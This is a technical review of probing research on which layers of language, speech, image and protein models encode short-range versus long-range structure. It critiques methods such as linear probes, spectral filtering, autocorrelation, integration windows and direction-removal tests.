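Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used gains to compare layers in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. They studied decoders that alternate full attention with more efficient layers, which either attend only to a local window or compress the past into a fixed-size memory. They inserted a fact into a long text and trained a linear probe to identify it from the final query token's vector. In the hybrid decoders, accuracy rose almost only at full-attention layers in the middle of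 the network. The efficient layers between them added little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In a decoder with full attention throughout, accuracy rose steadily across the middle layers.

A plot of raw scores could easily mislead here, because the residual stream also carries the fact through the layers that use less compute. Qiao and colleagues also checked the location by limiting full attention to about 2,048 tokens. This made prediction on long texts much worse, while the same limit on the layers that use less compute made little difference. Few studies of layer profiles have this kind of support.

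Inherited information may also change direction between layers. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) followed 17 concepts through 29 language models, including decoders such as GPT-2. At each layer, Henry took the difference between the average vectors of sentences with and without the concept, and divided each profile into regions around its local peaks. The directions at a region's first and last layers had an average cosine of 0.285, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Estimation noise alone would have lowered the cosine only to about 0.970. A flat profile can therefore hide a large change in direction, and a probe fitted at one layer may fail a few layers later even though the information is still linearly readable.

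Henry also compared the peak with the layer just after the region, where the direction had mostly settled. The later layer did better than the peak in 341 of 493 cases, but it did better than control layers of similar depth in only 263, about what chance would give. Later layers were better for this purpose, and the layer where the direction had mostly settled had no special advantage among them.

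### The order of linguistic tasks in BERT

The best-known claim about which layers hold which information comes from Tenney and colleagues' study of BERT. They used eight labelling tasks and gave each probe only the vectors inside one or two marked spans, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from the encoder. In the 24-layer model, the order from earlier to later layers was word class, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The 12-layer model had the same general order at roughly the same relative depths.

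"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" concluded that BERT represents the steps of a traditional language-processing pipeline in order. Because those steps go from single words to relations across a text, people also read the result as a progression from local to global.

Even in the original study, the order of the tasks across layers was clearer than the exact layers where each was resolved. For many tasks, scores improved most in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the model can resolve most examples early using shallow cues but needs more layers for the hard ones. Information about semantic relations was spread over nearly the whole network. The order also holds only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, then as an organisation (the sports team)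 after the semantic role had become clear.

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT. The mixing weights had several peaks and valleys, so no single layer held all the useful information for a task. *Model Internal Sleuthing* still describes the progression from surface features through syntax to meaning as well established in early transformers, but *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) cites a 2022 paper by Niu and co-workers and calls the pipeline idea heavily contested, because the probe may have learned the property by itself. It adds that researchers have rarely tested the idea beyond BERT.

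As in the filtered-tree study, if the probe learned the task by itself, that wouldn't easily explain why scores on the task rise with depth. The objection is stronger against a ranking of tasks, because a probe may need much less information from the encoder on some tasks than on others.

The most useful challenge for length scales comes from an older paper, *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021). It reproduced the original findings on seven of the tasks and then examined context length, the distance from the start of the earliest span in an example to the end of the latest. Within each range of context lengths, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities. But if all the dependency examples had context lengths of nine or more tokens and all the entity examples three to five, dependencies would have the higher expected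 layer.

Suppose dependencies have an expected layer of 2 for short examples and 5 for long ones, while entities have an expected layer of 3 for short examples and 6 for long ones. If 90% of the dependency examples are long, 90% of the entity examples are short, and all examples count equally, the averages are 4.7 for dependencies and 3.3 for entities. Dependencies then appear to come 1.4 layers later than entities, even though they come one layer earlier for both short and long examples.

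Slobodkin and colleagues correct for this by giving both tasks the same distribution of lengths. With c for context length and t₁ and t₂ for the tasks, the adjusted difference is

Σ_c [E(c, t₂) − E(c, t₁)] P(c | t₁)

In the invented example, this puts entities one layer above dependencies. In BERT, the adjustment changed one difference between tasks by 1.24 layers, making it more than 50 times larger, and cut another by 86%. Choosing the lengths for each task freely could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven tasks. Most of those choices would make odd datasets, but the result is enough to show that one collection of data can't establish a fixed order of tasks. Slobodkin and colleagues recommend plotting the expected layer separately for each range of lengths.

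The results support the local-to-global reading fairly well and count against the pipeline reading. In four of the tasks, including dependencies and coreference, the expected layer rose as the study included longer examples. Distance therefore seems to matter even when the kind of label stays the same. However, longer examples may also be harder in other ways, and the study has no separate baseline for each length.

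*Derivational Probing* supports the local-to-global order with a newer method. It fits a matrix B so that the distance ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖ between two words' vectors approximates the number of edges between the words in a grammatical dependency tree. A standard algorithm builds a tree from these distances, and the score is the share of correct edges. Using 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, the study scores edges inside small phrases separately from edges between the main verb and its direct dependents. The main verb's edges had the highest expected layer in all four sentence types and both sizes of BERT.

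The main verb's edges probably also span more words, so the result doesn't separate the effect of grammatical structure from that of distance. Comparing edges of equal length would separate them. The paper also links errors in subject–verb agreement to the layer at which the main verb's edges form, but the evidence from BERT-base is weak because the model failed on only 16 of 1,000 sentence pairs.

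### Trees of fixed and varying shape

Artificial grammars remove most of these confounds, but the order still depends on the data. In *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*, Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026) trained decoders on context-free grammars until their predictions closely matched the true next-token probabilities. Probes showed that early layers accumulate local patterns and later layers combine them into a compact summary for predicting the next token. Zhou, Wang and Yang also constructed a transformer that parses such grammars and whose depth is proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length. The trained decoders' predictions and vectors closely resembled those of the constructed transformer.

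According to Parley, those experiments used trees of a single shape. Parley trained its own decoders on either fixed or varying trees, all generated by one grammar with three levels of rules and eight symbols at each level. In the fixed trees, every hidden symbol has three children, so a sentence has 27 tokens. In the varying trees, it has two or three children with equal probability. The decoders had to predict only the last token. The main tests all used sentences from trees of the fixed shape, which occurs in about one in 8,000 of the varying trees.

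Parley fitted a separate linear probe for each layer, target and training checkpoint, on 32,768 standardised vectors from the residual stream. One target was the last token, read from the final position. The other three were hidden symbols, each read from the last position of its block: the height-1 ancestors of tokens 19–21 and 22–24, and the height-2 ancestor of the first nine tokens. The loss is cross-entropy divided by ln 8, so chance level is 1.

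For the fixed trees, an approximate formula for large vocabularies gives a best loss of about 0.33 with one level of rules, 0.17 with two and 0.13 with three. A three-layer decoder reached these losses one layer at a time. This is a clear local-to-global profile, but the expected layer would summarise it badly. If the embeddings do no better than guessing, the gains are 0.67, 0.16 and 0.04, and the expected layer is about 1.3, although the decoder needs all three layers to reach the best loss.

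In Parley, a three-layer decoder did not reach the best loss on varying trees, even with wider vectors and about ten million training steps. Parley conjectures that four layers are the minimum. Six layers trained more reliably, and twelve did no better than six.

The height-2 ancestor became readable in the middle of the network, which is around layer 3 in one of these decoders and layer 6 in the other. As with the two sizes of BERT, relative depth is a better basis for comparison than layer number. The ancestor's score then stayed level through the second half of the network, so the exact position of its peak would depend on noise. Predictions of the last token kept improving in the second half, and they took more layers to settle when they used all three levels of rules than when they used two. Sentences of other lengths gave roughly the same profile.

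These decoders go from short scales to long ones and then back to a single token. Plotting only the ancestors would show a local-to-global order, while comparing the nine-token ancestor with the last token would show the larger unit settling first. An encoder that restores masked words solves a similar problem, so its profile at masked positions might well have the same shape, but Parley's experiments don't test this.

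The profile also changed during training. After 1,024 steps, when the decoder used only the two preceding tokens, the loss levelled off within the first few layers. The ancestor of tokens 22–24 became readable next, which helped the decoder distinguish a true group of three at the end of the sentence from an accidental one. The ancestor of tokens 19–21 followed, and the height-2 ancestor came last. A profile from an undertrained model can therefore make the model's upper layers look unnecessary.

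### How far the peak moves

Batra and colleagues' survey of text models contains 617 peak layers, each from one combination of model, dataset, readout and probe, averaged over three random seeds. The table gives the percentage of peaks in each third of the network.

| Task or readout | Results | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 287 | 42.2 | 9.8 | 48.1 |
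| Multiple-choice questions | 90 | 33.3 | 34.4 | 32.2 |
| Sentence-pair classification | 158 | 13.3 | 30.4 | 56.3 |
| Sentence similarity | 82 | 13.4 | 40.2 | 46.3 |
| Classification token | 244 | 11.1 | 22.1 | 66.8 |
| Last token | 150 | 33.3 | 28.0 | 38.7 |
| Mean pooling | 144 | 61.1 | 9.7 | 29.2 |
| Sentence-pair readout | 79 | 22.8 | 38.0 | 39.2 |

Much of the apparent difference in peak layer between text classification and the tasks that compare two sentences is due to the readout. Text classification results peak early far more often, but they include all 144 results with mean pooling. Without those, only 33 of the remaining 143 classification results (23%) peak in the first third of the layers, and 67% peak in the last third.

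The choice of probe doesn't explain the pattern, because the survey has almost equal numbers of results from linear and nonlinear probes for every combination of task and readout (310 and 307 in total). The choice can still shift the peak in a particular encoder. In Zhao and colleagues' 12-layer encoder, selectivity peaks three layers apart for the two kinds of probe.

The position of the peak also varies with architecture. On a scale from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last, the median peak was at 0.17 for encoder–decoder models, 0.54 for decoders, 0.73 for encoders and 0.92 for encoders specialised in sentence similarity. These groups didn't all do the same tasks, so the medians are only a rough guide. Within the encoders, the middle half of the peaks ranged from 0.48 to 0.92.

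Many of these peaks are only slightly higher than the scores at other layers. Among encoders trained only to predict masked words and probed with mean pooling, 53.6% of the classification results peaked in the first third of the layers, but 87.5% had a layer there within 0.01 of the best score. For decoders answering multiple-choice questions from the classification-token position, the figures were 45.8% and 100%. If that position is the first token, as in BERT, a decoder's vector there contains nothing from the rest of the text, so its scores should be similar across layers.

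For multiple-choice questions taken together, the highest-scoring layers are spread almost evenly over the three thirds of the network. Batra and colleagues take this to mean that the answers depend on vectors at the ends of the network. Noise seems a likelier explanation, since the best layer beat the last by only 1.2 percentage points on average, and the highest of a dozen noisy scores would usually beat the last layer's score even if all the layers were equally good.

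## Applying the method to encoders of text, speech, images and proteins

Unlike the filtered trees, newspaper articles, recordings, photographs and proteins have no exact floors or built-in scales, so researchers have to estimate the floors and decide what counts as a short or a long scale. They can define scale with labels, such as phonemes and words in speech, or, without annotation, by how fast a vector's coordinates change along the sequence.

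### Filtering text vectors by frequency

Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, used a tool from audio processing to separate fast from slow changes. Take one coordinate of a layer's vectors and write down its value at each of N tokens, x₀ to x_(N−1). The discrete cosine transform expresses this sequence as a sum of N cosine waves, where the strength of wave k is

f_k = Σ_n x_n cos[(π/N)(n + ½)k]

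Wave 0 is constant, and wave N − 1 changes sign at every token. A filter sets some of the strengths to zero and reverses the transform:

x_n = (1/N) ( f₀ + 2 Σ_(k≥1) f_k cos[(π/N)(n + ½)k] )

Suppose a coordinate has the values 4, 2, 3 and 1 at four tokens. Its waves 0 to 3 then have strengths 10, 2.39, 0 and 2.07. Keeping only waves 0 and 1 gives the slow component, and keeping only 2 and 3 gives the fast one.

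| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Slow component | 3.60 | 2.96 | 2.04 | 1.40 |
| Fast component | 0.40 | −0.96 | 0.96 | −0.40 |

The slow component falls steadily along the sequence, while the fast one alternates around zero. They add up to the original values.

For inputs of 512 tokens, Tamkin and colleagues divided the waves into five bands. Wave k repeats every 2N/k tokens, which gives the periods below. (Tamkin and colleagues calculate N/2k, so the periods in their paper are four times too short. The names of the bands still fit, because a wave keeps the same sign for half a period.)

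| Band | Waves | Period in tokens | Intended scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 130–511 | 2–8 | Word |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | 8–30 | Clause |
| Mid | 9–33 | 31–114 | Sentence |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | 128–512 | Paragraph |
| Low | 0–1 | 1,024 or constant | Document |

Linear probes trained on BERT's token vectors, with every coordinate filtered, predicted word class best from the high band and topic best from the low band. For dialogue act, the function of an utterance (such as an apology or a hedge), the mid band did best and roughly matched the unfiltered vectors.

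*Spectral Probing* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) repeated the word-class and topic experiments. Word-class accuracy was 95.8% on the unfiltered vectors and 90.7% on the best single band. Topic accuracy was 41.3% on the unfiltered vectors and 71.2% on the low band.

Much of the 30-point gain probably comes from the filter itself, because filtering mixes tokens. The gain may not mean that BERT's token vectors already contained the topic, obscured by faster changes. In the example, the slow value at token 1 depends on all four tokens. With only waves 0 and 1 left, every token in a document gets a vector close to the document's average, so the probe amounts to mean pooling. Word frequencies alone often identify a topic, so averaging the input embeddings might be enough to find it. Measuring the encoder's contribution would require filtering those embeddings in the same way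 and comparing the scores.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also replaced the fixed bands with a learned filter, which gives each wave a weight between 0 and 1, trained together with the probe. With this filter, the probe reached 95.9% for word class and 72.1% for topic. They also tried it on multilingual BERT with seven tasks in six languages. The learned filter hardly changed the average accuracy for word class (92.4% to 92.5%), but raised it from 57.4% to 64.3% for sentiment and from 44.1% to 56.3% for inference between sentences. For these two tasks it kept mainly slow waves. For grammatical relations between words it put most weight on the mid-high range, which fits their usual span of several words. The filters learned for the same task in different languages overlapped by 94 to 98%.

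None of the learned filters removed the slow waves completely, even for word class. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues take this as a sign that word class sometimes depends on the whole sentence. That is plausible, but a wave that doesn't hurt performance may also keep a high weight because training does little to lower it.

Tamkin and colleagues also built the filter into the encoder. They split BERT's 768 coordinates into five groups, restricted each group to one band after the last layer, and continued training on masked words. Compared with a BERT given the same extra training, topic accuracy rose from 32.2% to 51.0% and dialogue-act accuracy from 47.1% to 54.0%, while word-class accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.4%. The modified model was also better at predicting words in the middle of a gap of 100 masked tokens. Here too the filter carries information between tokens, so the gains don't show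 that the original BERT had organised its coordinates by scale.

Neither study examines how its results vary with layer depth. Applying the five bands at every layer, with the filtered embeddings as a baseline, would show whether the slow components of the vectors gain information in later layers than the fast ones do.

### Speech, from sound frames to words

Speech encoders such as HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 turn the sound into one vector, called a frame, for every 20 milliseconds, then pass the frames through a 12-layer transformer. Both learn by filling in masked frames. HuBERT predicts which cluster of similar sounds a masked frame belongs to, while wav2vec 2.0 picks the true frame from among false ones.

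In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained both encoders on 960 hours of English and probed every layer at many points during training. Their probes had one hidden layer of 256 units. The table gives R² (the share of variance explained) for pitch in hertz. For the other labels, it gives F1, which combines precision and recall. The best layer is in brackets.

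| Label | After 100 updates | HuBERT, final | wav2vec 2.0, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch in hertz | – | 0.89 (1) | 0.92 (1) |
| Pitch above or below the speaker's median | 0.74 | 0.85 (7) | 0.86 (5) |
| Boundary between speech sounds | 0.65–0.68 | 0.76 (4) | 0.79 (1) |
| Phoneme, 38 classes | 0.18 | 0.76 (9) | 0.83 (8) |
| Position of the stressed syllable | 0.58–0.60 | 0.865 (7) | 0.88 (8) |

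An encoder is nearly untrained after 100 updates, so the second column serves as a baseline. It shows that only phonemes depend almost entirely on training. The early score for boundaries is not very impressive, because evenly spaced guesses would find more than half of them. A guess counts as correct if it is within one frame of a true boundary, and speech sounds in this corpus last about four frames on average.

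The order by depth holds from pitch and boundaries to phonemes but breaks down at stress, which belongs to a whole word yet peaks no deeper than phonemes do. The test for stress is weak, with only 600 recorded words from ten speakers and small differences between most layers. Stress can also be easy to hear locally, as a change in pitch or loudness, in which case its floor would be high.

Tanibata and colleagues conclude that the order reflects how abstract a label is relative to the sound. For example, both pitch labels describe a single frame, but pitch in hertz is clearest in layer 1 and relative pitch in the middle layers. Length scale may still play a part, because the test used new speakers. Judging whether a new speaker's pitch is high or low requires information about the voice, which the encoder may get from other frames. The profile for relative pitch is too flat to decide the question,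 with all 12 layers between 0.80 and 0.86.

The training target can also move the peak. HuBERT is trained in two stages, and the second starts again from random weights. The target clusters come from simple acoustic measurements in stage 1 and from the sixth layer of the stage 1 encoder in stage 2. Both stages used the same architecture and objective and ran for 250,000 updates, but the best layer for phonemes was layer 5 in stage 1 and layer 9 in stage 2. A linear probe put the peaks at the same layers, so the hidden layer of the probe didn't cause the shift. With one encoder per stage, some of the shift could be variation between training runs, but four layers out of 12 is a lot, so the best layer for phonemes under one training recipe may not hold for another.

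In wav2vec 2.0, probes predict both long and short labels less accurately in the last layers. Phoneme scores fall from 0.83 at layer 8 to 0.69 at layer 12, and stress scores fall from 0.88 to 0.64 in the top two layers. This is probably because these layers prepare the prediction of a masked frame, much as Parley's decoders return to a single token in the second half of the network.

For words, *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) uses canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of a vector's coordinates that correlate most strongly with weighted sums of the label's indicator variables. This measures roughly how well a linear function can read the label from the vector. Information about word identity peaked a couple of layers deeper than information about speech sounds, as the local-to-global order predicts.

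What the upper layers encoded again depended on training. In Whisper, which learns from transcripts, word information increased up to the deepest layer, while phonetic information peaked at an intermediate layer. A version of HuBERT trained to match speech with images lost much of its phonetic information in the final layers, but kept word information better than the original. Sounds and words thus seem easier to separate clearly when the training task rewards recognising words.

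### Images, from patches to objects

An image encoder typically cuts a picture into square patches and treats each as a token. A 224-by-224-pixel picture cut into patches 16 pixels wide gives 196 tokens. To test whether larger-scale features appear in deeper layers, one would label each patch with its texture, the part of the object it shows and the whole object, and then probe single patches. Classifiers trained on crops of increasing size would provide the minimum baselines.

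Most image probes instead predict the category of the whole picture from the average of all patches. Averaging hides the layer at which information about the object reaches a patch, but such experiments can still show whether the best layer depends on anything other than scale, as it clearly did in the 15 image encoders that Odonnat and colleagues probed.

They trained probes on clean photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten object categories, and tested them on copies with noise, blur, snow or altered contrast. As the damage got worse, the best-performing layer shifted earlier, even though the categories and the scale of the objects stayed the same. The later layers may be more closely adapted to the kind of image used in the encoder's training, so their vectors degrade more when the test images look different.

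The type of picture had a similar effect. Middle layers did better than the last one on Quickdraw's hand-drawn sketches. In the four encoders with 307 million parameters, the best combination of layer and reading point scored 4.1 to 8.4 points higher on these sketches than the usual final vector. The gain on CIFAR-10 was only 0.1 to 1.2 points, although the labels in both datasets name whole objects. Across all 18 datasets, the average gain was generally larger on harder datasets (rank correlation 0.87).

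If probe performance peaks in early layers for texture in one dataset and in late layers for objects in another, the difference may come from the images rather than the difference in scale. Comparisons of scales should therefore use several labels on the same images.

### Proteins, from neighbouring residues to distant contacts

In a protein encoder, the tokens are usually amino acids, also called residues, and the model is usually trained to predict masked ones. Proteins are a good test because the chain folds, which brings residues that are far apart in the sequence close together in space. Helices and strands are mostly local structures; in the most common helix, each residue bonds with the one four places further along. For the long scale, a probe can be trained to predict which residues at least 24 positions apart are in contact, meaning within about 8 ångströms of each other. If the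 local-to-global order holds, probes should detect helices in earlier layers than these contacts.

Because a contact belongs to a pair of residues, the probe needs two vectors. As with the span probabilities in Zhao and colleagues' study, a linear probe on the joined vectors can't check whether the two match. A bilinear probe can, since it multiplies their coordinates:

s(i, j) = h_iᵀ W h_j + b

With 768 coordinates per vector, W has 589,824 entries, so memorisation becomes a bigger concern than for helices.

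Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a probe predicts contacts in a protein. A protein with 200 residues has 15,576 pairs at least 24 positions apart. If 200 of these pairs touch, a probe that never predicts a contact is right 98.7% of the time. A better measure is the number of true contacts among the highest-scoring pairs. The baselines should include a probe given only the distance between the two positions in the sequence, because residues close together in the sequence touch more often than distant ones.

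Related proteins tend to fold in the same way even when their sequences differ considerably, so a random split would cause leakage by letting the probe use contacts learned from related training proteins. Each family therefore has to stay entirely on one side of the split.

### Autocorrelation of a layer's vectors

All these studies can only find what someone has labelled. Cagnetta and Acevedo measure the time scales in a layer directly, by asking how similar its vectors remain as the distance between two tokens grows. Let φ_t be the vector at position t, shifted and rescaled so that its mean is zero and its average squared length is 1. The autocorrelation at lag τ is

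c(τ) = E[ φ_(T−τ) · φ_T ]

where T is a reference position near the end of the text and E is the average over texts. If the vectors simply listed which token was present, with a single 1 among zeros, c(τ) would measure how much more often the same token occurs at both positions than chance predicts. In higher layers it measures the same kind of coincidence for whatever the vectors encode.

They first tried this on their decoder for the Random Hierarchy Model (see the section on controls for its joint regression on tree nodes). In layers 3 and 4 the autocorrelation falls in steps. In layer 4 it drops by a factor of about 13 between lags 7 and 8. The reference position is token 31 of 32. The decoder has complete information about the height-3 ancestor of tokens 17 to 24 once it reaches token 24, and it keeps encoding this ancestor up to token 31, seven tokens later. This ancestor accounts for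 74 to 83% of the autocorrelation at lags 4 to 7. An encoder could show a different pattern because it sees context from both sides.

On real text, the autocorrelation at a given lag generally increased with depth in all five decoders tested, which had between 160 million and 9 billion parameters. This looks like the local-to-global order, but part of the increase may have a simpler cause.

Suppose each vector is the sum of a document part, with variance 0.3, and a phrase part, with variance 0.7, which stays constant for four tokens and then changes. At lag 1, two tokens are in the same phrase three times out of four, so c(1) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.825. From lag 4 onwards, only the document part contributes, so c stays at 0.3. If a deeper layer had a larger document part, its whole curve would be higher, even if its phrase part still changed every four tokens.

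Cagnetta and Acevedo tested for this by shuffling the positions of the vectors within each text after the model had computed them. Shuffling destroys the order but keeps each text's average vector, so in the example c would be about 0.3 at every lag. In the decoder Gemma 2 2B, the shuffled autocorrelation also became flat, at a level that grew with depth. The vectors of one text therefore share a component that does not depend on their order and is larger in deeper layers.

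Subtracting each text's average vector removes that component. The corrected autocorrelation, summed over all lags, rises through the first half of the network and then roughly levels off. Sparse-autoencoder features follow a similar profile. In Gemma 2 2B, the average number of consecutive tokens for which a feature stayed active grew from 1.1 in the lowest layer to 1.8. After shuffling, this average stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 in every layer, so the growth depends on token order.

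Subtracting the average vector also removes genuine long-range information, because a topic that lasts for the entire text is part of that average. The levelling off therefore applies only to information that changes within a text.

Autocorrelation can grow with depth even without training. Before training, the decoder for the Random Hierarchy Model had an autocorrelation that hardly depended on lag and rose from 0.013 in layer 1 to 0.066 in layer 4. Nearly uniform attention explains this. Researchers who apply the measure to encoders should therefore include an untrained encoder for comparison.

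Unlike a probe, the autocorrelation can detect slow structure that nobody has labelled, and it has no parameters that could memorise anything. But it doesn't identify what persists. It also misses a variable that the model encodes in different directions at different positions, although separate probes for each position could find it.

#### The same idea in terms of frequency

Time scales can also be studied with the power spectrum, which gives the variance at each frequency f, because a slowly decaying autocorrelation means high power at low frequencies. In *Empirical 5/3 Spectral Scaling in Contextual Representations of Language*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) computed power spectra for texts of 1,200 tokens, using three BERT models (Chinese, German and Japanese) and a GPT-style decoder for English. They took the difference between each vector and the next and found that its power grew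 as f^α, with α close to 5/3 in the final layer, for periods of about 10 to 100 tokens. Static word embeddings and shuffled vectors gave different exponents.

Taking differences multiplies the spectrum by about f² at low frequencies, so the spectrum of the vectors themselves goes as f^(α−2). If this held over a wide enough range, the autocorrelation would decay as a power law:

c(τ) ∝ τ^(−(α−1))

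For α = 5/3, this gives τ^(−2/3). If the vectors were independent of one another, α would be 2, so the effect is smaller than 5/3 might suggest. The close fit (R² above 0.99) is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the factor f² alone would produce a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes.

A smaller α means slower decay, so Yang and colleagues' results for each layer help test whether models move from local to global structure with depth. German and Japanese BERT fit this order. Their α fell almost steadily towards 5/3 by the final layer, pausing at about 1.85 in layers 6 to 9. In Chinese BERT, α fell to about 1.5 near layer 7 and then rose again. The English decoder had a similar value from about layer 7 to layer 19 of 25, counting the embeddings. Decay in these last two models was slowest in the middle of the network. Language, texts and model all varied together, so the study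 can't show which caused the difference.

### Integration windows

A slow component in a vector may come from distant tokens, or merely from similar words along the text. To tell these apart one can change a distant word and see whether the vector changes. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, call the resulting curve an integration window. Let a[j] be one coordinate of a layer's vector at position j, and a*[j] its value after they replace the word at position k. The window is

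θ(Δ) = average of | a[k + Δ] − a*[k + Δ] |

over many texts and replacements. They divide it by θ(0), the change at the replaced word itself. The replacements were words that another model considered likely in that place, which kept the altered texts natural.

They used passages of 600 words and fitted the curve for each coordinate with a mixture of a power law and an exponential:

θ(Δ)/θ(0) ≈ c (Δ + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c) e^(−bΔ)

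In the 12-layer decoder GPT-2, the median share c of the power law rose from 0.108 in layer 1 to 0.274 in layer 11. The power law also flattened, as the median a fell from 1.02 in layer 3 to 0.51 in layer 12. The exponential decay slowed mostly in the lower layers, where b fell from 4.39 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 6.

Dividing by θ(0) could produce some of this by itself. If deep layers hold less information about the current word, θ(0) shrinks and the rest of the curve appears to rise. But the division can't explain the flatter power law, because it doesn't change the ratio between the power-law term's values at two distances. From distance 10 to distance 100, the term falls to 10% of its value when a is 1.02 and to 32% when a is 0.51.

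The encoder RoBERTa had windows that extended equally to the left and right. Skrill and Norman-Haignere combined the two sides and report similar trends with depth. This is fairly direct evidence that deeper layers of a text encoder draw on longer stretches of input.

An untrained GPT-2 had flat windows in every layer, apart from a peak at the word itself. Training therefore narrows the windows, most of all in the early layers. A long window is also weak evidence of what the vectors encode, because the untrained model takes in the whole text evenly but has learned nothing about language. Only a probe could establish whether a particular label can be read from its vectors.

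The opposite problem occurs with variables that depend on many words at once. If a vector encodes the average of 500 words, replacing one word changes the average very little. Replacing a word with a plausible alternative is also unlikely to change the topic. The window may then look short even though a probe would find excellent information about the topic in the vector. Replacing whole sentences or paragraphs would test such long scales better.

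Skrill and Norman-Haignere also tested whether the windows follow the units of language. They joined five 12-word sentences and removed punctuation and capital letters. They then compared the influence of replacements at equal distances, with and without a sentence boundary in between. In GPT-2, a boundary made almost no difference in layer 1 (a median drop in influence of 0.003) but a larger one in layer 12 (0.074). The drop grew similarly with depth in RoBERTa, and in GPT-2 when they used six-word noun phrases instead of sentences.

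Paragraph boundaries had no greater effect than sentence boundaries, though one would expect them to have if the layers built up a hierarchy of ever larger units. However, ChatGPT wrote the test paragraphs, and the topic didn't always change clearly from one to the next.

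## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A variable that a probe can read may have no effect on the output, because it is a by-product of other features, a leftover from an earlier layer, or a correlate of the variable the model relies on. An encoder predicts a masked token from the final vector at that token's own position, so the last layer's vectors for the visible tokens don't affect the prediction. Even if a probe reads the root of the tree from one of those vectors with high accuracy, the model can't be using it from there.

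Belinkov's review covers the early evidence. In the experiments mentioned earlier, by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), probes learned to predict a property that was of no use for the model's task. Elazar and co-workers (2021) removed properties such as word class from a language model's vectors and found that easily readable properties didn't always matter much for predicting words. In a more favourable case, Giulianelli and co-workers (2018) used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's vectors, and the model then did better on sentences that test subject–verb agreement. Whether a model uses what a probe reads therefore varies, and measurements of the vectors alone can't determine this. For example, Cagnetta and Acevedo lowered the autocorrelation of language-model activations by removing persistent features, but this doesn't show what the features do for prediction.

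### Removing the probe's direction

The simplest intervention takes the unit vector w along the probe's weights and subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

The remaining layers then run on h′. Researchers often take a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the model needs the variable, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

Both inferences assume that the variable is gone from h′. *Refit the Probe* checked this by fitting a new probe to the altered vectors. The study trained five kinds of four-layer model (a transformer, two versions of the state-space model Mamba, and two older recurrent networks) to output a running label at every position. The label was whether the number of ones so far was odd, the product of the permutations so far, or the current depth of nested brackets. None of these models is a masked-word encoder. The study trained each combination of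 model and task four times, giving 60 cases, and in 58 of them the new probe scored within 0.02 of the original score.

Removing the probe's direction doesn't show whether the model needs a label, as a small example from the paper illustrates. Suppose the vector stores a label y twice, h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly. If the later layers use the first coordinate, the output collapses, but if they use the second, the output doesn't change.

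In the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, the label was most readable in the last layer, just before the model had to output it. The model certainly uses the label at that point. Yet removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%, according to the main text. An appendix gives drops of 19% and 32% for two of the models on the odd-or-even task, so the exact size is uncertain. The output can therefore depend entirely on a variable even if this test shows almost no drop in accuracy.

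Standardising the vectors before fitting a probe can also make a deletion test misleading. Converting the probe's weights back to the original vectors' scale requires dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, which emphasises coordinates that vary little. In a pretrained Mamba, the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one, so deleting it could hardly have had an effect.

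### Removing everything a linear probe can read

One remedy is iterative nullspace projection, which Elazar and co-workers used. This method fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another probe to what remains, and continues until no new probe beats chance. Removing many directions harms the model no matter what information they contain, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. The table shows the accuracy lost by the transformers in *Refit the Probe*, as a share of their accuracy above chance. These transformers use 128-dimensional vectors.

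| Task | Layer | 32 directions, from probes | 32 directions, random | 96–100 directions, from probes | 96–100 directions, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | Last | 0.516 | 0.000 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Permutations | Last | 0.491 | 0.004 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Bracket depth | First | 0.829 | 0.038 | 0.932 | 0.586 |

For bracket depth, the fair comparison is at 32 directions, since deleting 100 random directions already destroys more than half of the performance. The first two rows are better evidence that the method works than that the models do anything surprising, since erasing a label from the last layer of a model that must output it should severely damage performance. The bracket result is more interesting because the three layers after the erasure didn't make up for it.

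In one Mamba run on the odd-or-even task, the model performed as well as before even after complete erasure. Removing 23 directions from the last layer left a new linear probe at 0.514, where chance is 0.5. The model had only the edited vectors to produce its answer from, so the answer must have survived in a form that the probe couldn't read.

*LEACE* (2023) achieves linear erasure in one step. Its central theorem is that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess, in cross-entropy or any other convex loss, if and only if the average vector is the same for every value of the label. This is equivalent to zero covariance between every coordinate and the label. LEACE is the linear map (plus a constant) that meets this condition with the smallest mean squared change to the vectors. For a label with two values, let d be the difference between the two average vectors, μ the overall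 average and Σ the covariance matrix. The general formula then reduces to

h′ = h − d · [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)] / [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d]

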